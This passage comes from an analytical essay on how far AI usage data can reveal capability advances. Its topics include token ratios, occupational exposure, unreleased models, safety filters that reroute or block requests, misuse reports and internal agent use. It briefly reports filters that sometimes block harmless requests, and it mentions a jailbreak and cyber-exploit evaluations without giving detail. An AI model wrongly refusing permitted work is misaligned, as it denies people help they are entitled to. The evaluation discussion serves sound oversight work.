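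OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* later changed the definition to compare the top 10% of firms each month with the middle 10%. On that measure, the ratio rose from 2.6 in January 2026 to 8.3 in June. Both groups had access to the same models, so unequal access can't explain the increase. Typical firms may have been leaving a growing amount of the models' ability unused.

Coding agents may explain most of the widening, though. Suppose typical firms did not change, and leading firms kept their January habits but added Codex. To go from 2.6 to 8.3 times the typical level, leading firms would need Codex to produce about 69% (5.7/8.3) of their tokens. This is close to the 64% of output tokens that Codex produced across all enterprise customers in June. The ratio may therefore mainly reflect which firms had adopted a product that uses a great many tokens. Typical firms with little software to write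 might have had less reason to adopt it.

Another difficulty is that firms are ranked by the same measure used to compare them. The top 10% are the firms that used the most tokens per person that month, so a firm that spends June rewriting an old billing system may count as a leader in June but not in July.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) tracked firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and June 2025. These firms generated nearly four times as many output tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. New customers can't account for this growth because the group of firms was fixed, and neither can Codex, because ordinary ChatGPT still made up the overwhelming majority of use. The researchers conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work. They cite research in which firms kept finding uses for earlier technologies long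 after adopting them. But OpenAI also released better models over those nine months, and firms could give accounts to more staff, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from learning.

People may also leave ability unused because they have no time to check the results. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. A model that could do twice as much correct work would be of limited use to someone already struggling to read their agents' output.

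### Observed, theoretical and reported exposure

Token counts say little about which tasks people leave undone. For that, researchers compare occupations' tasks with three measures of "exposure" to AI.

| Measure | What makes a task count |
|---|---|
| Observed exposure | People use Claude for it at work often enough to pass a minimum |
| Theoretical exposure | A language model could at least halve the time it takes |
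| Reported exposure | People in the job think AI could do it entirely on its own today |

In March 2026, Anthropic compared observed exposure with theoretical estimates that Eloundou and colleagues had published in 2023. For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. The gap was smaller for some individual jobs, such as computer programming, which had an observed exposure of 75%.

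The share of computing work that Claude could do but people don't use it for is less than 61%, because Anthropic gives a task full weight if people automate it but only half weight if they work on it together with Claude. If people did every covered task together with Claude, an observed exposure of 33% would mean that they used it for tasks taking up 66% of working time. The true coverage lies between 33% and 66%. Observed exposure also leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT, Gemini or other models.

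The Decoder cautions that the theoretical estimates are also uncertain. They reflect what language models could do in early 2023, so they may be too low for current models. About 3% of observed Claude use was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as not feasible, which suggests either that models have since become able to do some of these tasks or that some of the ratings were wrong. Observed exposure also doesn't require success, so it may include tasks that people tried and Claude failed.

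Some feasible tasks remain unused for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies as fully feasible for a language model. Anthropic agreed that a model could in theory speed this up, but had never observed Claude doing it. It lists legal constraints, the need for particular software and human checks among the general reasons for such gaps. A change in pharmacy rules could therefore make this task appear in usage data without any change in the models. (Developers also withhold some abilities from users altogether, which is a separate problem.)

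Reported exposure comes from Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers it linked to their use in May and June 2026. Anthropic asked users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own and offered five answers, from "almost none" to "nearly all". Across occupations, the reported shares were systematically higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure.

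Reported exposure should be lower than theoretical exposure even if both are accurate, because AI must do more to complete a task alone than to halve the time a person needs for it. Reported exposure also exceeds observed exposure, which suggests that users know of abilities the usage data miss, but Anthropic offers the simpler explanation that nobody does every task listed for their occupation and that the survey reached heavier users. An accountant who spends all day on reconciliations might correctly say that AI could do most of the job, even though it could do a much smaller share of the tasks listed for accountants.

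The respondents were also unusual. About 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, so the survey doesn't cover people who hardly use Claude, and they presumably leave the most of its ability unused.

People with at least 15 years of work experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. They may know of difficulties that beginners overlook, and many respondents said AI lacks judgment and an understanding of context. People who more often handed whole tasks to Claude gave higher estimates. Delegating may have taught them what Claude can do, or they may have delegated because they already believed it was capable. If they learned by delegating, people who rarely delegate may be underestimating the models.

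### What longer-term users get from the same model

People can also fail to get good results on tasks they do bring to a model. Newer Claude.ai users succeed three to four percentage points less often than longer-term users on the same tasks. Anthropic found that the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for each additional year since the user signed up, so easier requests probably don't explain the longer-term users' higher success rate.

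The five-point gap in success rates that Anthropic found between experienced and new users before adjusting for tasks could arise solely because unsuccessful users leave, although Anthropic suggests that people learn by doing. Suppose half of new users succeed 75% of the time and the other half 59%, for an average of 67%. If 80% of the first half and 20% of the second remain after six months, the remaining users succeed 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 59% ≈ 72% of the time, five points more than newcomers, even though no one has improved. Comparing people on the same task and model doesn't remove this effect, because the two kinds of user may differ within every task.

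Whichever explanation is right, some people get more from the same model than others do, as experts also do in Claude Code. If newer users could match longer-term users, about four more of every 100 conversations would succeed. That is a modest amount of unused ability, much smaller than one might expect from the sevenfold difference in reasoning tokens. But the estimate covers only tasks that people already bring, and it relies on Claude's own judgment of success, which could favour clearly written conversations.

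### When usage catches up late

Even an ability that spreads quickly can take over a year to have its largest effect on usage. Suppose a new model can do something useful to 1,000 law firms. Ten firms use it in the first month, and the ratio of users to non-users then doubles every two months. That ratio starts at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, so half the firms use it after

2 × log₂ 99 ≈ 13 months.

On this kind of S-shaped curve, use grows fastest at the halfway point. By then the developer would probably have released several newer models, and analysts could easily credit the latest one with the rise.

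Codex's growth among lawyers may partly reflect their discovering what agents could already do for them. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that weekly enterprise users of Codex in legal roles had grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold among engineers. The starting number was presumably small. If one legal employee in 1,000 used Codex in February, 108-fold growth would bring the share to about 11%. Codex had been available since April 2025, and it runs on the same underlying models as ChatGPT. However, OpenAI also released new models and made its agents easier to use for office work between February and August.

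OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tested how closely business use follows gains in ability. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that requests to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active user between April and November, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. These models' share of requests therefore grew 2.5-fold. OpenAI also compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales, and found that the share of use going to these models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the GDPval benchmark, with a correlation of 0.34.

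A correlation of 0.34 means benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.69, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. The rest could come from departments starting to use abilities that models already had, from differences in their needs, or from gains that GDPval doesn't measure.

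A developer could give a year-old model a sample of this year's requests, taken from conversations people have agreed to share, to estimate how much of a rise in usage comes from people catching up with what models could already do. If the old model handled most of the requests well, the ability was at least a year old when usage rose.

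## Which capabilities never appear in usage data?

Some of the largest advances of 2026 did not appear in usage data because the public could not use the models behind them. In other cases, people used a model, but a filter blocked their requests or the developer left their traffic out of its samples. Models could therefore be very good at hacking or mathematics even if each makes up a small share of recorded usage.

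### Unreleased models

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used internal models to solve several famous problems in mathematics. One was the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof, which OpenAI's models found on 18 October. The next day the proof was in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October.

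On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument.

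No one could have predicted these results from public usage data. People outside a company cannot send requests to its internal models, so work done with those models never enters the traffic the company samples. The data would also have come out too late. OpenAI published the smoothing proof eight days after finding it, while Anthropic took eight weeks to publish its usage figures for November 2025.

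Adding internal sessions to the samples would have helped very little, because a model has to prove a theorem only once. One successful session would fall far below Anthropic's minimum size for publishing a cluster. The same would be true if a mathematician had found the proof with a public chat app. Usage shares measure how often people ask for something, and few people ask for a proof of a famous conjecture.

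Published proofs are much better evidence of this ability because anyone can check them. But they also have a selection effect, since companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they don't. The proofs therefore show that a model can solve some open problems, but not how often it succeeds.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing that included up to $100 million in API credits.

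Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses how large the jump was. It separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025.

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
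|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April version) | 7 | 3–13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1–5 |

The intervals overlap, but other evidence also favours a large jump. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could often write exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models could rarely do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

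Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes the disagreement partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

No source-code benchmark for finding weaknesses had room left for improvement, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The count is the closest thing to a public usage record for the restricted model, but the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, spending 3.6 times as much on an older model would have produced the May figure.

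Other evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Those tools had already scanned curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concludes that the gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear, and that the model's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

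The consumer figures for April and May could not have shown any of this, because ordinary users had no access. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Anthropic had added filters for cybersecurity questions, so even then the public record could show only part of this ability.

### Blocked and rerouted requests

When Fable 5's filters detect a question about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using one model's outputs to train another), they send it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, reports that Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

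A low overall rate can hide heavy filtering in a small domain. If biology made up 2% of sessions, Anthropic could reroute all of them and still keep the overall rate below 5%.

If Opus 4.8 answers the question, the usage data may still count the conversation as biology, so biology's share stays the same while its success rate reflects the weaker model. A user who gets an unhelpful answer may give up or go to another company, which lowers the share. The system may also flag the conversation as a possible violation, which can remove it from the sample. In each case the data understate what Fable 5 can do.

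The rules also change from month to month. US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart, within weeks of their launch. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that prompted the controls.

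By 7 August, Anthropic had loosened the biology filter to reduce false positives, cutting blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could help someone cause harm (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Suppose people bring 1,000 biology sessions a week to Fable 5, and the filter catches 300. If the filter is loosened to catch 85% fewer, it catches 45, and Fable 5 handles 955 sessions instead of 700. Usage rises 36%, although neither the model nor its users have changed. Going back to the stricter filter would cut usage by 27%, which someone might read as evidence that the model had got worse at biology or that scientists had lost interest.

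Anthropic's study of scientists covered sessions from 2 August to 30 September, so nearly all of its data come from after the August change. If Anthropic extended the study back to July, the looser filter could account for part of any growth in biology.

Anthropic filters these subjects because an advance in them could help people attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Usage data are therefore least informative about the abilities for which early warning would be most valuable. Evaluators can partly get around this by testing a model without its filters or a restricted-access version of it, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview.

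Developers could also count requests before a filter acts on them. With a fixed classifier, this count would show whether demand in a domain had changed. A second count, of blocked requests, would show whether the filter had become stricter. Neither would measure how well the model could have answered. People may stop asking about a subject once they learn the model refuses it, so the filter would eventually affect even the first count.

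### Misuse reports

Developers sometimes publish reports about accounts they have banned for fraud, hacking or other abuse. These reports partly make up for the missing data because they can describe in detail what one person tried to do and whether it worked. One well-documented case of an unskilled person using a model to break into a company would be better evidence of the model's hacking ability than a change in cybersecurity's share of conversations.

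Trends in these reports are much harder to interpret. A developer can report only the abuse it detects, and it chooses which cases to publish. If a developer described 10 hacking cases one year and 20 the next, attempts might have doubled, or the developer might have started catching 10% of them instead of 5%. Skilled attackers are probably best at avoiding detection, so the reports may leave out the most capable uses. It is also often unclear whether the attacker needed the model or merely saved time with it.

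### Traffic outside the samples

Anthropic's November 2025 sample of Claude.ai conversations excludes those flagged as possible violations. Suppose legitimate security work makes up 1% of traffic and flagged hacking requests another 0.2%. If a better model attracted five times as many hacking requests, they would rise to about 1% of traffic, but security's published share would still be about 1%.

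Usage data also covers business use unevenly, and the outside research groups' samples left it out. Anthropic drew METR's Claude Code sample only from consumer users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. People working on confidential software have good reason to refuse, so the sample may underrepresent some of the most demanding programming.

Interviews can cover a little of what the samples miss. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A consumer sample would probably miss such uses, since a company that reorganises a department around Claude is likely to use a business account. But 58 companies are too few to give usage shares for narrow domains, and because all of them were customers, the interviews provide little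 information about firms that found Claude unsuitable.

The API figures also exclude firms that use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, because Anthropic counts only traffic that reaches it directly. If banks mostly bought access through a provider they already used, the figures could miss a large increase in banking work. If a bank then switched to Anthropic's own API, work it had been doing for a year would look new.

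Nobody has a central record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. This matters for safety because people who expect a hosted model to block their requests have a reason to use one they control. If AISLE is right about small open models, someone could search for software flaws privately, and outsiders might learn of it only when they reported a flaw or used it in an attack.

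### Physical work

Anthropic noted in January 2026 that transportation and material-moving jobs, such as driving trucks and handling freight, account for a much smaller share of Claude use than of US employment. We can infer very little about progress in robotics from this gap. A chatbot can explain how to load a pallet but can't lift the boxes, so warehouse workers would have limited use for it even if robots had become very good.

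A robot's abilities depend on its sensors, its mechanical parts and the software that controls its movements. That software may run on the robot itself, without a chat model. If a warehouse robot learned to pack fragile goods, there would be no reason for the number of conversations about packing on Claude.ai to change. Even if the robot used Claude for planning, the API record might show a written plan but not whether the robot dropped the box.

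A rise in conversations about physical work would also be ambiguous. When a plumber asks which valve to use, the classifier may match the conversation to a plumbing task, which could be mistaken for progress in robotics even though Claude only gave advice. When an engineer has Claude write control software for a robot arm, the software might contribute to progress in robotics, but the conversation probably counts as computing and could be lost among millions of other coding requests.

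A useful record would have to come from the companies that make or operate robots. It might include how many hours the robots worked, how often a person had to intervene, and how many attempts at each task succeeded. Even then, operators would choose the easiest sites first, so success rates could fall as robots moved into harder ones.

### Inside Anthropic

Staff at AI companies can use models before the public does and without some of the usual restrictions. Wilmers and colleagues' study of Anthropic's workforce is the closest available to an early view of this use.

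The study's ratio of six agent hours to every employee hour in August 2026 depends heavily on the counting method. According to Park's Korean summary, the researchers added up the time of every agent in a session, including any that the main agent had started. They counted human time as 40 hours a week per employee. At six to one, the average employee's agents ran for a total of 240 hours a week. A week has only 168 hours, so some agents must have run at the same time. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one, or 760 agent hours a week per person.

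Agent hours are a poor measure of ability. They would fall if a new model finished the same work in half the time, and rise if employees learned to run twice as many agents on easy tasks. The count excludes waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person, so including shorter waits could change the count considerably.

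The figures also depend on which agents are counted. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the six-to-one figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own. The site reports that when these are counted along with the agents that employees start, agent hours first exceeded human hours in March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, gives May instead. The later date may refer only to the agents that employees started.

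The study also breaks some of its results down by department. The researchers estimated how long an employee would need to read a week of agents' output at 250 words a minute, to show how much text agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the hours in the table below. The word counts are those hours multiplied by the reading speed.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Words |
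|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million |

Agents in engineering and research wrote about 35 times as much per person as agents in marketing. Some of the gap is probably because changing software can involve long files and test results, while a marketing team may need only a few paragraphs. Still, finance staff appear to give agents far more work than one might expect from their occupation's small share of public usage.

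Finished work is a better measure than hours or words. Wilmers and colleagues tracked outputs such as engineers' code commits (saved changes), lawyers' contracts, salespeople's deals and invoices processed by accounts staff. Commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Wallstreetcn reported that output also rose for the lawyers, salespeople and accounts staff.

More commits could mean smaller ones, so the researchers also looked at how much code people added and how well it lasted. They followed 192 engineers who adopted agents and 74 who did not. Adopters added much more code after they began using agents. When the researchers compared work by the same person in the same month and part of the codebase, they found that colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code the person had written. Park notes that engineers chose when to adopt agents, so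 some may have done so just as they started a large project. But the similar reversal rates make it less likely that the extra code was mostly bad.

Hiring decisions gave a more specific sign of progress. In January 2026, teams that used Claude heavily began to question how many junior technical staff they needed. One employee said the improvement for performance engineers, who make software run faster, had "basically overnight" changed what the company was looking for in new hires. Evaluators could have used that observation to choose their next test, but Anthropic didn't publish it until that October.

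Internal use is sometimes similar to public use. In an earlier study using August 2025 data, Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers used Claude most often to fix code and to understand the company's codebase. Debugging was also among the most common public uses at the time. The staff may have had better tools or harder problems, but outsiders would have learned little new from a list of their most common tasks.

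Anthropic's employees are also unusual users. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one described an "eternal pressure" to work as fast as possible and use Claude for everything, so some of their use may reflect company culture more than what the models do well. The company also benefits if readers believe its product transforms work. Bot Mutiny reports that, shortly before an expected stock market listing, outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. They cannot easily check the results because Anthropic released aggregate figures without the underlying data.

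The main limitation for tracking capability is that the study divides use by department and job, with no category for mathematics, and its main measures do not separate released models from unreleased ones. The study came out on 16 October and gave readers no reason to expect Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP five weeks later.

### Proposals to report internal use

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures as a first example. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work.

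Regular figures like these would cover work that public usage data miss completely. They would need a stable definition of "leads", because a person may choose the question and judge the result while Claude does everything in between. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down development. The share could then fall because of the agreement, even if the models were just as capable as before.

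Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor the measurements, verify safety practices and report incidents. This would be much better than asking outsiders to trust a chart, provided the evaluators could publish their findings.

But the proposed measurement of AI's work covers only AI research and development. An internal model could become much better at virology or number theory without changing it. To reveal such advances, a company would have to report what its unreleased models can do in each domain and when they first did it. That could help competitors, and attackers could learn what to try from reports about hacking. Evaluators inside the company could receive those details privately and publish only that an unreleased model had made a large advance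 in a domain.

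## How should a shift in usage be read alongside other evidence?

An evaluator who follows several hundred kinds of work can't test all of them every month. Changes in usage can help the evaluator decide which to test next, once they have ruled out explanations unrelated to the AI's ability. For example, if a developer reports that bookkeeping rose from 0.5% of conversations in March to 0.8% in June, and the evaluator finds no such explanation, bookkeeping may be worth testing next.

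### Ruling out other causes

The easiest thing to check is whether the measurement changed, which can happen even in official statistics. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts AI use from a Bureau survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The survey originally asked about AI in producing goods or services, and by September 2025 the rate had not passed about 13% for firms of any size. In November the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and by October 2026 the rate for the largest firms was 40.7%. Some of that jump must be growth, but the two series can't show how much.

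The evaluator can check a shift in bookkeeping against neighbouring categories. If financial analysis fell by 0.3 points while bookkeeping rose by 0.3, the classifier has probably moved conversations from one to the other. Generic categories need more care. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that 15.1% of ChatGPT use fell under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations where O\*NET lists that task. They attribute this to classifiers usually not knowing the user's job, so that a lawyer's changes to a contract look like editing. Progress in legal drafting could therefore appear as growth in editing.

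The evaluator can next check for calendar effects by comparing usage with the same months a year earlier, or by comparing countries whose financial years end at different times. A list of new features, price changes and usage limits between March and June will show whether the product could be responsible, and including usage of the company's other products will catch work that moved between them. Holding the weights of user groups constant removes the effect of a changing mix of users, as far as the published groups allow.

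A survey can help with what remains. Bick and colleagues write a task's share of chats as

share = ω × a × n / C

Here ω is the task's share of all work, a is the fraction of workers doing the task who use AI for it, n is the number of chats per piece of assisted work, and C is the total number of chats, in matching units. Their national US survey measures the fraction a directly by showing each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asking which ones they do and which they use AI for.

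Bookkeeping's share rose by a factor of 1.6. If the survey showed adoption among people who keep books rising from 30% to 36%, a factor of 1.2, and ω and C had not changed, n must have risen by a third. Bookkeepers may be handing over more of each job, or the model may need more attempts to get it right. But the survey has only about 3,500 workers per wave, so an occupation with 1% of employment would have about 35 respondents, and a six-point change could easily be chance.

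Learning may change usage substantially even when the group of users stays the same. Bick and colleagues found that the task alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the individual together explain 44%. They also estimated that when people use AI for ten percentage points more of their other tasks, they become 5.4 to 7 points more likely to use it for a given task. That estimate assumes that people who use AI more don't end up with different tasks within the same broad occupation. If the estimate is roughly right, someone who learned to use a model for email may start using it for bookkeeping a few months later, even if the model hasn't changed.

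### From usage to a test

If the rise remains after these checks, the evaluator can look at task length, success and delegation within bookkeeping. For example, people might have gone from asking how to record one refund to handing over a quarter's transactions. As with legal work, longer tasks with steady success would suggest that models have improved, while more delegation alone would add little evidence of that.

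It helps to find an outcome that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. In bookkeeping, for example, the finished ledger should agree with the bank statement. A transcript showing that they match would be better evidence than the user's thanks, although two errors can cancel out.

The evaluator can then commission a controlled test, using tasks of the same kind and length as those people have started to bring. For example, accountants could prepare ledgers with known errors and grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Running an older and a newer model in both the old and the new version of the product would separate the effect of the model from the effect of its tools. If the newer model scores higher in both versions, the model has improved. If both models score higher only in the new version, a feature such as a spreadsheet connection is probably responsible. If all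 four combinations score about the same, people may have discovered something the older model could already do.

The test needs to be fairly large. With 100 ledgers per combination and success rates near 50%, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of about seven points, so only a gap of about 14 points would be hard to attribute to chance. With 400 ledgers per combination, a gap of about seven points would be enough. Testing every combination on the same ledgers usually reduces the number needed.

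### Four combinations of usage and scores

| Usage | Test scores | Likeliest explanations | Next thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Models improved and people noticed; or a new product coincided with a better model | Run the old and new models on recent requests |
| Up | Flat | A change in users, season, product or classifier; people discovering an existing ability; a test with no room left at the top | Follow a fixed group, then try longer or harder tasks |
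| Flat | Up | People haven't discovered the ability; law, cost or checking holds them back; the test doesn't resemble their work | Look at absolute counts, then have practitioners try their own tasks |
| Flat | Flat | No advance; or neither measure can register one | Find out whether the public can use the ability, and test an unrestricted model if not |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, coding usage changed while SWE-bench scores stayed flat, even though coding had improved. Fable 5, by contrast, scored higher, but the amount of merged work did not increase.

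A fall in usage needs one extra check before it goes into the table, because people may have moved the work to an agent or the API.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives the chance of an advance, A, after seeing some evidence, E:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) P(A) / [P(E | A) P(A) + P(E | not A) P(not A)]

The percentages below are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured how often usage rises with and without an advance. The example starts with a 25% chance that models have advanced in the domain.

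| Evidence | Probability after an advance | Probability without one | Resulting chance of an advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rises | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Share rises, and a fixed group moves to longer tasks | 30% | 6% | 63% |
| Share doesn't rise | 40% | 70% | 16% |
| No rise in a domain closed to users | 100% | 100% | 25% |

After a rise in share, the probability of an advance is 0.60 × 0.25 / (0.60 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.75) = 0.15/0.375, or 40%. A rise together with longer tasks is five times as likely after an advance as without one, which gives a probability of 63%. That factor of five already includes the rise, so multiplying it by the factor of two for the rise would count the same evidence twice and give 77%.

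If the share of usage doesn't rise, the chance that a model has advanced falls only from 25% to 16%, because advances often leave the share unchanged. In a closed domain, usage would stay at zero whether or not a model had advanced, so the chance remains 25%.

The same numbers can be used to compare how many tests each rule requires and how many advances it misses. Suppose there are 200 domains and models have advanced in 50. The share rises in 30 of those 50 and in 45 of the other 150. An evaluator who tests every domain with a rise runs 75 tests, finds 30 advances and misses 20. An evaluator who waits for a fixed group to move to longer tasks runs only 24 tests, but finds 15 advances and misses 35. If tests take few resources and a missed advance could be dangerous, it makes sense to test whenever the share rises, even though that is the weaker signal.

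A good test is stronger evidence of an advance than the shift in usage that prompted it. If a test shows a gain 90% of the time after an advance and 10% of the time without one, a positive result raises the probability of an advance from 25% to 75% without any usage data. If a rise in usage share has already raised that probability to 40%, a positive result raises it to 86%.

### Acting on usage alone

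Marketing can cause false alarms. In a month when a developer advertises to accountants, bookkeeping's share might have a 55% chance of rising even if there has been no advance, up from 30%. A rise would then increase the estimated chance of an advance only from 25% to 27%. Developers could also influence which domains officials examine by making a product free for one profession or changing a default.

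Missing a real advance because usage stayed flat is more dangerous than a false alarm. If evaluators waited for usage to rise before testing hacking or virology capabilities, they could miss improvements, because filters and restricted access can hold usage down. Those domains need testing on a fixed schedule, including on restricted and unreleased models.

Usage data also draws attention to whatever is already popular. Bick and colleagues compared chat data from three developers with their own survey, using the same 332 O\*NET activities. The ten largest activities made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat data but only 22% in the survey, so part of the concentration probably comes from how classifiers assign chats. An evaluator who followed the largest categories would keep testing editing and software design, and might never reach the specialised work within them. Ranking domains by change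 relative to their own past would help, though small domains would then top the list by chance more often.

Testing some domains at random would also help. In the example with 200 domains, testing 75 at random would reveal about 19 advances, compared with 30 from testing the domains where share rose. Random testing finds fewer advances, but it is the only way to learn how often models advance without a rise in usage. Evaluators need that information to replace the invented 60% and 30% with real figures.

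### Usage data in public monitoring

The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April covers both usage and capability. The two sides planned to use the Economic Index to study natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services, and to hold technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute about emerging capabilities. Anthropic also said it would take part in joint safety and security evaluations, under an arrangement like those it has with institutes in the US, UK and Japan.

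Officials who saw an unexplained jump in AI use in healthcare could ask the institute to test whether AI capabilities have advanced. But the memorandum doesn't require this and has no legal effect. Usage data also hardly cover physical work, which makes up much of the work in agriculture and natural resources.

In the United States, proposals for collecting usage data are mainly about jobs. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the Workforce Transparency Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Under the bill, companies could choose to give the Labor Department aggregated data on task-level use and how it changes, and the department would publish it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill. Combined data could show whether AI use for bookkeeping had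 grown overall or customers had only switched between companies. But participation is voluntary, so the totals could also change because a company joined or dropped out.

A separate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would encourage companies to share adoption data and require the Labor Department to develop benchmarks for which tasks AI may automate, according to CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). If the data and the benchmarks used the same task categories, the department could compare usage with test scores for each occupation. At a Senate hearing in July, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples".

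Other official efforts rely on surveys. The UK's *AI adoption survey 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) examined how businesses are adopting AI and what stands in their way. A letter released by Sen. Young's office urged US statistical agencies to make fuller use of their existing surveys to study AI. Surveys can cover people who don't use AI, who are missing from developers' records, and can record their reasons. If accountants said that regulations prevented them from using a model, flat usage would be weaker evidence that the model was poor at accounting.

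The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web-traffic data from the company Similarweb. The data provide a check that doesn't depend on developers, but they don't show what people asked the chatbots.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists "AI ecosystem monitoring" as one of its research areas. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI developers and government safety institutes. The monitoring would help detect coordinated misuse by groups of agents, trace harmful open-weight models and identify vulnerable users. These purposes concern harm more than progress, but someone looking for misuse might also notice a new ability.

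*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes mandatory reporting of AI capabilities to governments and protection for whistleblowers, instead of relying on usage data. These measures could cover models that the public can't use. The paper acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so governments would still have reason to look at how people use the models that are available.

### Sampling, linked surveys and outside access

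Some of the necessary data collection has begun. Daily sampling would let Anthropic compare the days before and after a model release, but the monthly totals that outsiders get are too coarse for that. When OpenAI launched Signals, it planned to update it quarterly. Signals excludes people who have opted out of having their data used for training.

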